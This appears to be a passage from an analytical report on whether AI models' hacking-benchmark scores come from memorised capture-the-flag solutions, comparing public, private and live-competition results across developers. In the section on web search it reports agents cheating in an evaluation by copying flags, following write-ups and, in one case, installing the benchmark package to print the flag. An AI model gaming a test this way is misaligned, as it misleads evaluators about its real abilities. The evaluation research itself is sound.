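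Memory of CTF write-ups probably doesn't explain this trend. A write-up might teach an agent one of the steps, but no competition has published this 32-step chain. The steady rise in the average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress than the number of complete attacks, which is noisy. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be due to chance.

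AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. It is also unclear whether an agent that stalls lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Some of the improvement may therefore be in persistence and planning. The range is also easier than a real company's network, since nobody defends it and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

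### Public and private scores for the same model

Some developers report results on both a public benchmark and a test of their own. The Peters follow-up includes both scores for two OpenAI models from 2025.

| | CVE-Bench (public) | OpenAI's internal CTF tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 80% | 76% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The internal score rose by at least as much as the public one, and the gap between them shrank from 13 points to 4. This would be good evidence of transfer if the internal tasks were held out. But a developer can build an internal test from old competition tasks, in which case both scores could reflect remembered solutions. The two tests also measure different things, since CVE-Bench uses flaws in real web applications. At most, these four scores show that OpenAI's progress over those three months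 was not confined to one well-known benchmark.

The offensive hacking section of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives detailed results for 50 private Irregular tasks but no score on a public hacking benchmark to compare them with. Forty were Atomic Tasks, and the other ten came from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer, multi-stage attacks. Irregular rated 14 of the tasks easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and 1 expert. Each agent worked without help in a sealed-off environment and could issue up to 1,000 commands.

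The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50 tasks. Reflection AI describes the easy tier as effectively saturated, with most models solving all or nearly all of it, but Beam, an open-weight model, solved only 9 of the 14 easy tasks. Beam also solved about half of the medium tasks. Every model solved between one and six of the 14 hard tasks, and only one model solved the expert task.

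Six out of 14 is 43%, well below the figure of about 60% that Irregular reported for hard tasks in late 2025. The two results can't be compared directly, even though the tasks came from the same private supplier, so the gap doesn't show that models have got worse. Irregular's figure was an average for the most capable models of any kind, while Reflection AI compared Beam with other open-weight models, used a scaffold it had not tuned for security work and may have had a harder selection of tasks.

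Irregular also tested Beam. Beam's average success rates on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, and it completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios from start to finish. These results roughly agree with Reflection AI's own and are a useful check by someone other than the developer, although Irregular also wrote the tasks.

### Saturation

These comparisons can't reliably detect contamination once models solve nearly every task. A model with log-odds of success of 3 on the public tasks scores 95%. If contamination adds 1.5 to its log-odds on every task, its score rises to 99%. On a 40-task benchmark like Cybench, that is a gain of one or two tasks, too few to distinguish from luck. The same increase in log-odds would add about 13 tasks for a model that started at 50%.

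Saturation can also make transfer look better than it is. Once a public score reaches 100%, only the score on a harder private test can still rise. An analyst who compared the gains of the next few models would find large private gains and no public ones, however much of the public test the models had memorised.

Private tests are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without failures on long tasks, AISI can't set a clear upper bound on a model's time horizon. AISI keeps the token limit because without it, success rates are too high to calculate horizons at all. It accepts that the limit understates what models can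 do. The effect is probably largest for the newest models, since they make better use of large token budgets.

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company had found public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so Slater has a reason to call standard tests inadequate. He also said that Armadin's agents surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. A determined team can evidently raise public scores very quickly, and those scores may reveal little about how the underlying model would perform elsewhere.

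*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, also concludes that AI capabilities now exceed the simpler test settings of the past. It recommends tests with active defenders, which are more expensive to build and whose results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI plans to add defences to its ranges, and Irregular released a new benchmark in late June 2026. Replacing a saturated test makes sense, but it starts a new series of scores, which leaves out older models unless somebody goes back and tests them. That becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model. Peters, for instance, wanted to include GPT-4 and early Claude and Gemini models but could no longer get access to them.

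### The limits of secrecy

Reflection AI argues that memorisation of earlier solutions can't explain a strong result on Irregular's tasks, because Irregular has not released them. This is a reasonable assumption for a new private test, but it becomes less safe each time someone uses the test.

When evaluators run a private task on a developer's servers, the developer gets a record of the task and of any successful attack. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" can use up to a billion tokens, though much of that is the same material read repeatedly. Agreements between evaluators and developers, which outsiders seldom see, determine whether any of this material could end up in a later model's training data. AISI has been testing models since 2023, and Irregular used one fixed set of tasks in each tier for about 18 months, so the developers of the leading models have had many chances to collect these records.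 There is no evidence that any of them trained on the records. Evaluators can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

Unpublished private tasks can also resemble public ones. The people who write them know the same techniques, and many of their ideas will be similar to ones used in old competitions. Irregular says it avoids overlap with public challenge sets, which should exclude near-copies. But it partly attributes its late-2025 jump in scores to better-curated training data. If that means more practice on expert-style security problems, part of the private gain could be shallow generalisation. "The Last Ones" is less open to this objection because it looks so different from a CTF task.

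Finally, outsiders can't check the results. A reader who doubts a Cybench score can download the tasks and run the model again. For the Atomic Tasks, the reader has to trust Irregular about the difficulty ratings, the grading and the absence of exposed flags, and CAISI's experience with its own unpublished tasks shows that careful evaluators make such mistakes. Averages also hide the most useful information, which is how each model did on each task. With those results, anyone could fit the item response models described earlier and look for tasks that suddenly became easy for only one developer's models, which might indicate a leak. Evaluators could publish the results under anonymous labels without revealing anything about the tasks.

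## Comparisons between developers

Memorisation might help some developers' models more than others. If one company trains on far more write-ups than its rivals, its models' scores should drop more on private tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did much better on the benchmarks its developer chose than on those CAISI chose. However, the evaluation can't show a drop between public and private hacking tasks, because it includes no private hacking test.

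### Two months behind or eight

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite of nine benchmarks, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The eight-month figure comes from the Rasch model described earlier, with ability converted to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving the same task, a difference of 1.15 in log-odds. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose imply a difference close to zero between these two models.

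| Benchmark | Subject | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | public | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) |
| PortBench | software | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
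| SMT 2025 | mathematics | public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the suite's five science and mathematics benchmarks, all of them public, it led Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it.

CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks as held out, but neither tests hacking. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are abstract puzzles that a few outside organisations may have seen.

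### A public benchmark mistaken for a private one

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, calls CTF-Archive-Diamond a public benchmark, though some press accounts called it private. The mistake is easy to make because the May report mentions non-public benchmarks and shows this one in the same chart as PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

The benchmark consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from a teaching platform run by Arizona State University. The tasks apparently come from pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, which is open source, so anyone can download the challenges, and some have published solutions. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 challenges from the archive, originally used in competitions between 2011 and 2025, and found matching write-ups for 150 of them. They searched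 only one collection of write-ups, so the number of challenges with write-ups is probably higher.

V4 Pro did badly on a public hacking benchmark, even though DeepSeek could have trained on its tasks. If the memorisation argument is right, a model that had trained heavily on those tasks would probably have done well.

The 32% is also less certain than the other two scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used the item response model to estimate its score on the full set. The estimate assumes that the same tasks are hard for V4 Pro as for other models, so it could be wrong if V4 Pro is unusually weak in one category or has memorized particular solutions. CAISI gives neither the number of tasks it ran nor a margin of error. GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, also scored 32%, and that score was not estimated this way.

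### From SWE-bench Verified to PortBench

The suite has one public and one private software engineering benchmark, which allow a rough check of the general claim that some developers' models' scores drop more on private tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix reported faults in well-known open-source projects. The table combines results from the May and July reports. Its last column is calculated from the published percentages and is not an official estimate.

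| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0% | 78.0% | 0.18 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.76 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79% | 60% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% | 1.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.45 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.48 |

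The falls range from about 0.2 to 1.5, and the margin of error on most of them is around 0.4 either way, so chance can't explain the whole spread. Nor can PortBench simply being harder, because the Rasch model would then predict the same fall for every model. The spread also doesn't match the split between Chinese and US developers. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both fell by about 1.5, and V4 Pro fell by slightly less. OpenAI's two models are near opposite ends of the range.

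CAISI uses PortBench to question Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2. The company places the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The objection is fair, and GLM-5.2's score did fall more than Opus 4.6's between the two benchmarks. However, it did not fall more than Opus 4.8's, so the result can't support a rule about developers.

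These numbers are only a rough guide. PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes, so its average score is not a probability of success, which the Rasch model requires. Agents also had twice the token budget on PortBench. The private tasks may have been less private for the US models, which CAISI accessed through cloud services, than for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which it ran on its own servers.

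The same July table also gives scores on two hacking benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench (the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine). Since both are public, they serve as a control, and secrecy can't cause any difference between their scores.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | ExploitBench (public) | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% | 0.36 |
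| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% | 1.25 |

In this comparison, the models' falls differ by as much as 0.9 even though both tests are public, and GPT-5.5 has the largest fall instead of the smallest. Models evidently have uneven strengths, and changing the kind of task can make their falls differ by nearly as much as moving from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench did. The falls on the software tests differ by somewhat more, up to 1.3, so contamination could still account for part of that difference.

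### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 on one public hacking test and one that appears to be private. This assessment comes closest to the comparison needed to answer the question.

| | ExploitBench (public) | "The Last Ones" (average step reached, out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 |
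| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |

On both tests, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. On ExploitBench, it failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so through 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts.

If Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 came from remembering public information about the flaws in Chrome, it should have shrunk or vanished on the network attack. It didn't, but this is weak evidence because there are only three entries, one of them an average over several models. Two unrelated tests would rank three entries in the same order one time in six. The setup also affects the scores. CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench rather than 24%, probably because some detail of the test or its scoring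 had changed.

The comparison also depends on how private "The Last Ones" is. It is best described as a private test with a published outline. AISI built the range itself. The joint assessment says that it used "public and private benchmarks", reports results from only two tests, and calls only ExploitBench public, which implies that the range is private. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the range's goal, which is to steal data from a protected internal database, and lists the main stages, including stealing credentials and moving between machines. It also cites a separate paper about the range. A model trained on these descriptions would know roughly what kind of attack to expect, but it would still have to find the flaws and passwords.

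### The open-weight lag on hacking

A model's lag is the age of the leading model whose score it matches. Lags are easier than scores to compare across tests of different difficulty, because a harder test lowers scores overall but shouldn't change which older model is the closest match. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

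| Open-weight model | Test | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US suite, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US suite, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
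| GLM-5.2 | US hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The most relevant evidence is that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a four-month lag, in both the US and UK evaluations. The US estimate rests mainly on public benchmarks, while at least some of the UK tasks are unpublished. The UK result held at all four difficulty levels. If memorizing public benchmarks had raised GLM-5.2's scores much more than those of Anthropic's models, GLM-5.2 should have matched an older model on the UK tasks. But leading models come out every few months, so this comparison would miss an advantage worth only a month or two of progress.

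How many of the UK tasks are private also matters. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker says that AISI commissioned some of its CTF tasks and adapted others from public ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The advanced tasks are therefore more likely to be new, but the suite also includes adapted public tasks.

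GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, the other leading US model, on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond (70.5% to 65.6%), and The Decoder reports that it also scored slightly higher on the expert-level UK tasks. Both leads are small, but they suggest that GPT-5.5's high public score reflects real strength on CTF-style problems.

The lag was longer on "The Last Ones". V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model on hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro could be losing ground on private tasks, or it could be less persistent. AISI's range results can't separate weak persistence from a lack of hacking skill. GLM-5.2, for instance, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then made no further progress.

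### Explanations other than memory

Benchmark selection probably accounts for some of the gap between two months and eight. A developer that runs many benchmarks and reports only the best results will make its model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a model's standing against its rivals varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and the developer reports only the better half. The better half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported results would overstate the model's standing by 0.4 log-odds, about a third of the 1.15 separating V4 Pro from Opus 4.6.

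CAISI committed to its suite in advance, which prevents it from choosing benchmarks after seeing the results, but the eight-month lag still depends on how CAISI weights them. It gives its five subjects equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks and PortBench, which makes up half of the software score, carry 50% of the total weight, and they are the three on which V4 Pro was furthest behind Opus 4.6. The lag would presumably be shorter if mathematics and science counted for more. The lag is a reasonable summary of general ability but a poor guide to hacking in particular.

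The effect of scaffolds is harder to rule out. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent, which makes the comparison fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This check shows that the model was running properly, but it didn't test how well the model worked with the agent software. Small details can affect scores even on simple question-answering tests. In the July evaluation, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

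Token budgets could also distort the gaps. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive-Diamond. It counted output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input, including material the model rereads, at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new tokens and processes 20 million input tokens in total would use 692,000 weighted tokens. A model that thinks at length before each step will use up its budget sooner than a concise one, and may fail a task it would have solved with more tokens.

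McFadyen and colleagues found that token limits far above the usual ones still hold models back. They examined ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, though the researchers counted any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. Newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a tight limit might hold back the newest closed models most and make the lag look shorter than it is.

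The token budget doesn't explain the four- and five-month lags on the UK hacking tasks. AISI first gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated the comparison with 50 million on the larger set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. However, AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

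Developers can also raise scores by training models for well-known types of test, without the models memorising any answers. Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on only 486 transcripts of successful attempts at 274 challenges from the pwn.college archive. Two existing models had produced the transcripts, sometimes with write-ups as hints. After training, scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points across InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and the largest model reached 31.9%. The gains didn't come from the test answers, because the researchers had removed three challenges that overlapped with these benchmarks and stripped the write-ups from the transcripts before training.

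Practice of this kind could produce either real skill or the shallow generalisation discussed earlier, and Zhuo and colleagues had no private test that could distinguish them. It also creates a problem for CTF-Archive-Diamond, which seems to draw on the same archive, because a developer that trained on these challenges would be practising on the benchmark itself, perhaps unintentionally. Old CTF tasks used to be awkward to train on because getting them to run again could take a lot of time (*CTF Archive*, 2025). The archive and the training environment built from it remove most of that work. If only some developers have used them, scores on this public benchmark could differ for reasons that have little to do with general hacking ability.

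Gaps in training data might also explain a weak hacking score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the result to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained largely on its models' outputs could do well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits without having memorised any test. The accusation is unproven, and a weak hacking score is poor evidence for it. GLM-5.2, from a different Chinese developer, shows the reverse pattern in CAISI's results: it lags less on hacking (about four months) than overall (six months).

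## Old tasks against live competitions

None of the comparisons between developers paired a public hacking benchmark with CTF tasks that were certainly new to the models. A competition still in progress provides such tasks, because write-ups normally appear only after it ends. A model can't have trained on the solutions, and an agent that searches the web won't find them. A few days is also too short for a developer to improve its model for the event, as Anthropic points out in an account of its own entries. A model may still recall known techniques or be familiar with the same organisers' earlier tasks.

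### How CTFusion runs agents in a live event

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to enter several agents in a live competition without disrupting it for the human players. If each agent had its own account, the extra accounts would distort the team rankings. If the agents shared an ordinary account, the first to solve a task would close it for the rest.

CTFusion gives all the agents one account and puts a proxy, a relay program, between them and the competition. Each agent downloads a task, works on it in its own sealed-off container and sends its flag to the proxy. The proxy forwards only the first correct flag for each task to the competition, so the public scoreboard shows a single solve. It checks later flags from other agents locally. Each agent has its own record of which tasks are solved, so none gets a hint from another's success.

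The five events took place in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. Lee and colleagues chose them from 192 competitions because they were international, ran on suitable software and covered a range of task types. They entered GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. In D-CIPHER, a planning agent delegates work to an executing agent. The scores are pass@3, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

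For comparison, the same six pairs of model and scaffold attempted 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench under the same rules. Those tasks date from 2017 to 2023, and the models' training cutoffs fall between April 2024 and early 2025. The training data could therefore include the old tasks but not the live ones.

### The gap between old and live tasks

Every pair did better on the old tasks. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

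| Model | Scaffold | Live competitions | NYU CTF Bench | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% | 0.78 |
| All six pairs | | 6.3% | 14.4% | 0.93 |

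The percentages are consistent with 176 live tasks, which makes the overall scores 66 solves out of 1,056 attempts on live tasks and 156 out of 1,080 on old ones. Chance can't explain the overall gap, because its margin of error is about 0.3 either way, or somewhat more since all six pairs attempted the same tasks.

With both scaffolds combined, the gap is 0.94 for GPT-4.1, 0.97 for Gemini and 0.87 for Claude. (The GPT-4.1 figure uses the table's live average of 7.4%. The paper's text gives 7.1%, a difference of one task.) The Rasch model predicts this pattern if the live tasks are simply harder by about 0.9. Contamination would also produce it if all three models had learned the same amount from the same write-ups, which is quite possible for models trained at around the same time.

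The equality is also uncertain, because each model's gap has a margin of error of at least 0.5. One model could have gained noticeably more from memory without the experiment detecting it. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that old benchmarks inflate scores but keep the ranking. That may be right, but the live ranking is based on 26, 22 and 18 solves, so a few lucky ones could have changed it.

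### Were the live tasks harder?

Lee and colleagues say they can't separate difficulty from contamination, and call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their only measure of difficulty is the weight that CTFtime, a site that ranks hacking teams, gives each event based on participation, past placings and a community vote. The weights average 31.6 for the old events and 39.6 for the live ones, so by this measure the live events were harder on average, though Lee and colleagues describe the two sets as broadly comparable. Three of the five live events had weights of about 25, while SekaiCTF and UIUCTF had weights of 55 and 69.

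SekaiCTF alone accounts for a good part of the gap. Five of the six pairs earned no rank there, presumably because they solved nothing. If so, dropping its 37 tasks would raise those five pairs' live score from 5.6% to 7.1% and cut their gap from 0.97 to 0.72. Dropping the event because of its results would bias the comparison, but the gap should not depend this much on whether one of five competitions is included.

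NYU CTF Bench takes its tasks from the qualifying rounds and finals of the CSAW competition. Agents succeeded in 6.5% of their individual attempts at qualifying tasks and 3.4% of their attempts at finals tasks, a fall of about 0.67 in log-odds. That is roughly 70% as large as the fall from old tasks to live ones, and secrecy can't explain it because all of the CSAW tasks are old and public.

Difficulty could thus account for most of the gap, though nothing shows that it accounts for all of it. If the live tasks were at least as hard as the old ones, the 0.93 is best read as a rough upper bound on how much remembered solutions added, on average, to these models' log-odds on NYU CTF Bench.

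The ceiling applies only to these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic withdrew the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Lee and colleagues finished their experiments. Newer models score higher and may remember more. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes an April 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the 200 NYU tasks with an extended version of D-CIPHER. If the gap were still 0.93, Opus 4.5 would solve about 36% of tasks like those in the five live events, but confirming this would require an experiment.

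The budget probably held the agents back too. On the old tasks, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent hit the $3 limit. Another 30% hung, for instance because the agent opened a text editor and never exited. Only 24% ended with the agent giving up. Such limits affect tasks that need more steps the most, so a larger budget and a more reliable scaffold might somewhat narrow the difference in difficulty.

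### What web search added

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and reran it on the old tasks. Its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from a website or file, and in the other 8 it found and followed a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, loaded the task and printed the flag.

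The two scores are consistent with 68 and 130 solves out of 540, so the search tool added about 62. The 71 logged cases could account for the entire increase, but Lee and colleagues don't say how many of them earned a point or how many of those tasks the agent would have solved anyway.

The instructions required the agent to begin every task with a web search, which made lookups more likely. Lee and colleagues defend this by saying that human players also search for techniques and similar cases. The log of a 2023 task called target_practice supports their defense. The agent searched for common types of task, read a general tutorial site and then worked out the attack from the program itself. The version without search also solved this task, so the tutorial may not have been necessary. Running the same agent in a live competition would be a useful follow-up, because a search there can still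 turn up techniques but not the answer.

The lookups show how easily an agent can find answers to old CTF tasks, but they don't help explain the gap between 14.4% and 6.3%, because the agents in that comparison had no search tool.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to measure memory directly by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment", and telling the agent to rely on its own reasoning. The share of old tasks solved fell from 14.4% to 9.4% with GPT-4.1 and from 12.8% to 10.0% with Gemini. The combined total fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the agent's success probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

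That conclusion is too strong for a difference of 14 solves. The fall is 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points if the two runs are treated as independent. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more sensitive. It would show whether 14 tasks were lost and none gained or, say, 30 were lost and 16 gained. The baseline scores also match those from the main experiment exactly, so they seem to come from the earlier runs. If so, the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of any change in the models or their servers since then.

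It is also unclear what the prompt does. Lee and colleagues intend it to block memories of particular solutions but not general security knowledge. However, a model could reasonably apply a ban on "any pre-trained knowledge" to general facts about buffer overflows, or become more hesitant and give up sooner. Either response would suppress skill. The prompt may also fail to stop a model from using a remembered solution. Adding the same sentence to the prompt on new tasks would help distinguish suppressed skill from blocked memories. If success fell there by a similar proportion, the prompt would be suppressing something other than remembered answers.

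The survey by He and colleagues wrongly attributes the 29% fall to removing the 71 lookups. The two figures come from different experiments. Also, if each lookup had earned a point, removing all 71 from the search agent's total of about 130 solves would have cut its score by more than half, rather than 29%.

### Stronger entries in 2025

Better agents than CTFusion's had already done well on new tasks in spring 2025, but only at some events. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions that year. Two were defensive contests, in which teams protect a network from human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in one and 6th of 9 in the other. The remaining five were CTFs.

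| Competition | Tasks solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF (March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans (March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | none | – |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | none | – |
| Airbnb (June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude solved 95% of the tasks at one event and none at another three weeks later, although the tasks at both were new. Novelty alone doesn't stop these agents from solving tasks, so a low score in a live competition doesn't mean that their public benchmark scores came from memorization.

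The PicoCTF result allows a loose comparison of old and new tasks from one source. InterCode-CTF consists of old picoCTF tasks, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported a score of 95% on it in 2024. Claude scored 78% at the 2025 event, which is about 1.7 lower in log-odds. But the live event ranged from beginner to expert level, the models and scaffolds were different, and InterCode agents had five attempts at each task. Claude also made its slowest progress during the part of the event when an Anthropic researcher was typing tasks into a chat window by hand. It did far better with direct access to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

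Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, ran the AI vs. Humans event with the training platform Hack The Box. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks. One of the four is listed as FCT, from an unnamed frontier lab. Its rank and score match Claude's, so this is almost certainly the same result as Anthropic's. The best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams.

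The event's design favoured agents. Petrov and Volkov used only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks, which an agent can solve on its own machine without attacking a server. They also set the difficulty so that React&Plan, one of their own agents, would solve about half the tasks, based on its results on older tasks of the same style.

That calibration is also an unplanned test of transfer. React&Plan later solved 14 of the 20 new tasks, or 70%. If its score on the old tasks had been inflated as much as CTFusion's overall gap would allow, it should have solved about 6. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and the new tasks may have been easier than planned. Still, there is no sign of a drop, and this comparison at least used the same agent on old and new tasks of the same style.

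### The same agents a week later

The following week, some of these agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box competition. CAI did best among them, solving 20 of 62 challenges and finishing 859th, after solving 19 of 20 the week before. Palisade's agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had also solved 19 of 20, but it solved 5 of the 62. React&Plan solved 2.

Both events used new tasks, so contamination can't explain the difference. Petrov and Volkov attribute their own agents' poor results to scaffolds that couldn't handle external machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. CAI fell less, but its log-odds still dropped by 3.7 between two live events on the same platform. That drop is four times the 0.9 gap in CTFusion between CSAW and five unrelated competitions, so we can conclude little from the CTFusion gap.

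Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, and found that agents could solve half of the tasks that took a median participant about an hour. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes from mostly public tasks, although memorization would be expected to make the public horizon longer. This difference is little evidence about memorization, because many of Peters's human times came from the fastest team in each competition, and it shows little more than how much a horizon depends on whose times are used.

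By the autumn, a model could rank high at harder events. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 came 25th out of 368 teams at the ASIS qualifier, 49th out of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd out of 518 at snakeCTF. ASIS has a CTFtime weight of 96, well above any of CTFusion's five events. In one ASIS cryptography task, GPT-5 worked out that the random noise hiding a secret key was slightly biased and used 19 signed messages to recover the key. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, while the median time for the 32 human teams that solved the task was almost six hours, counted from the task's release.

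The ranks sound better than the number of solves, which was 10 across all three events. Many teams solve very little at difficult competitions. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing, as did Claude, so a single solve would have put Claude in roughly the top 30%. Ranks also depend on which teams are counted. CAI's 859th place at Cyber Apocalypse was in the top 11% of registered teams but only the top 22% of those that solved at least one task. The share of tasks solved is more useful than rank for judging transfer, but Reworr and colleagues don't give it.

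### The best results since late 2025

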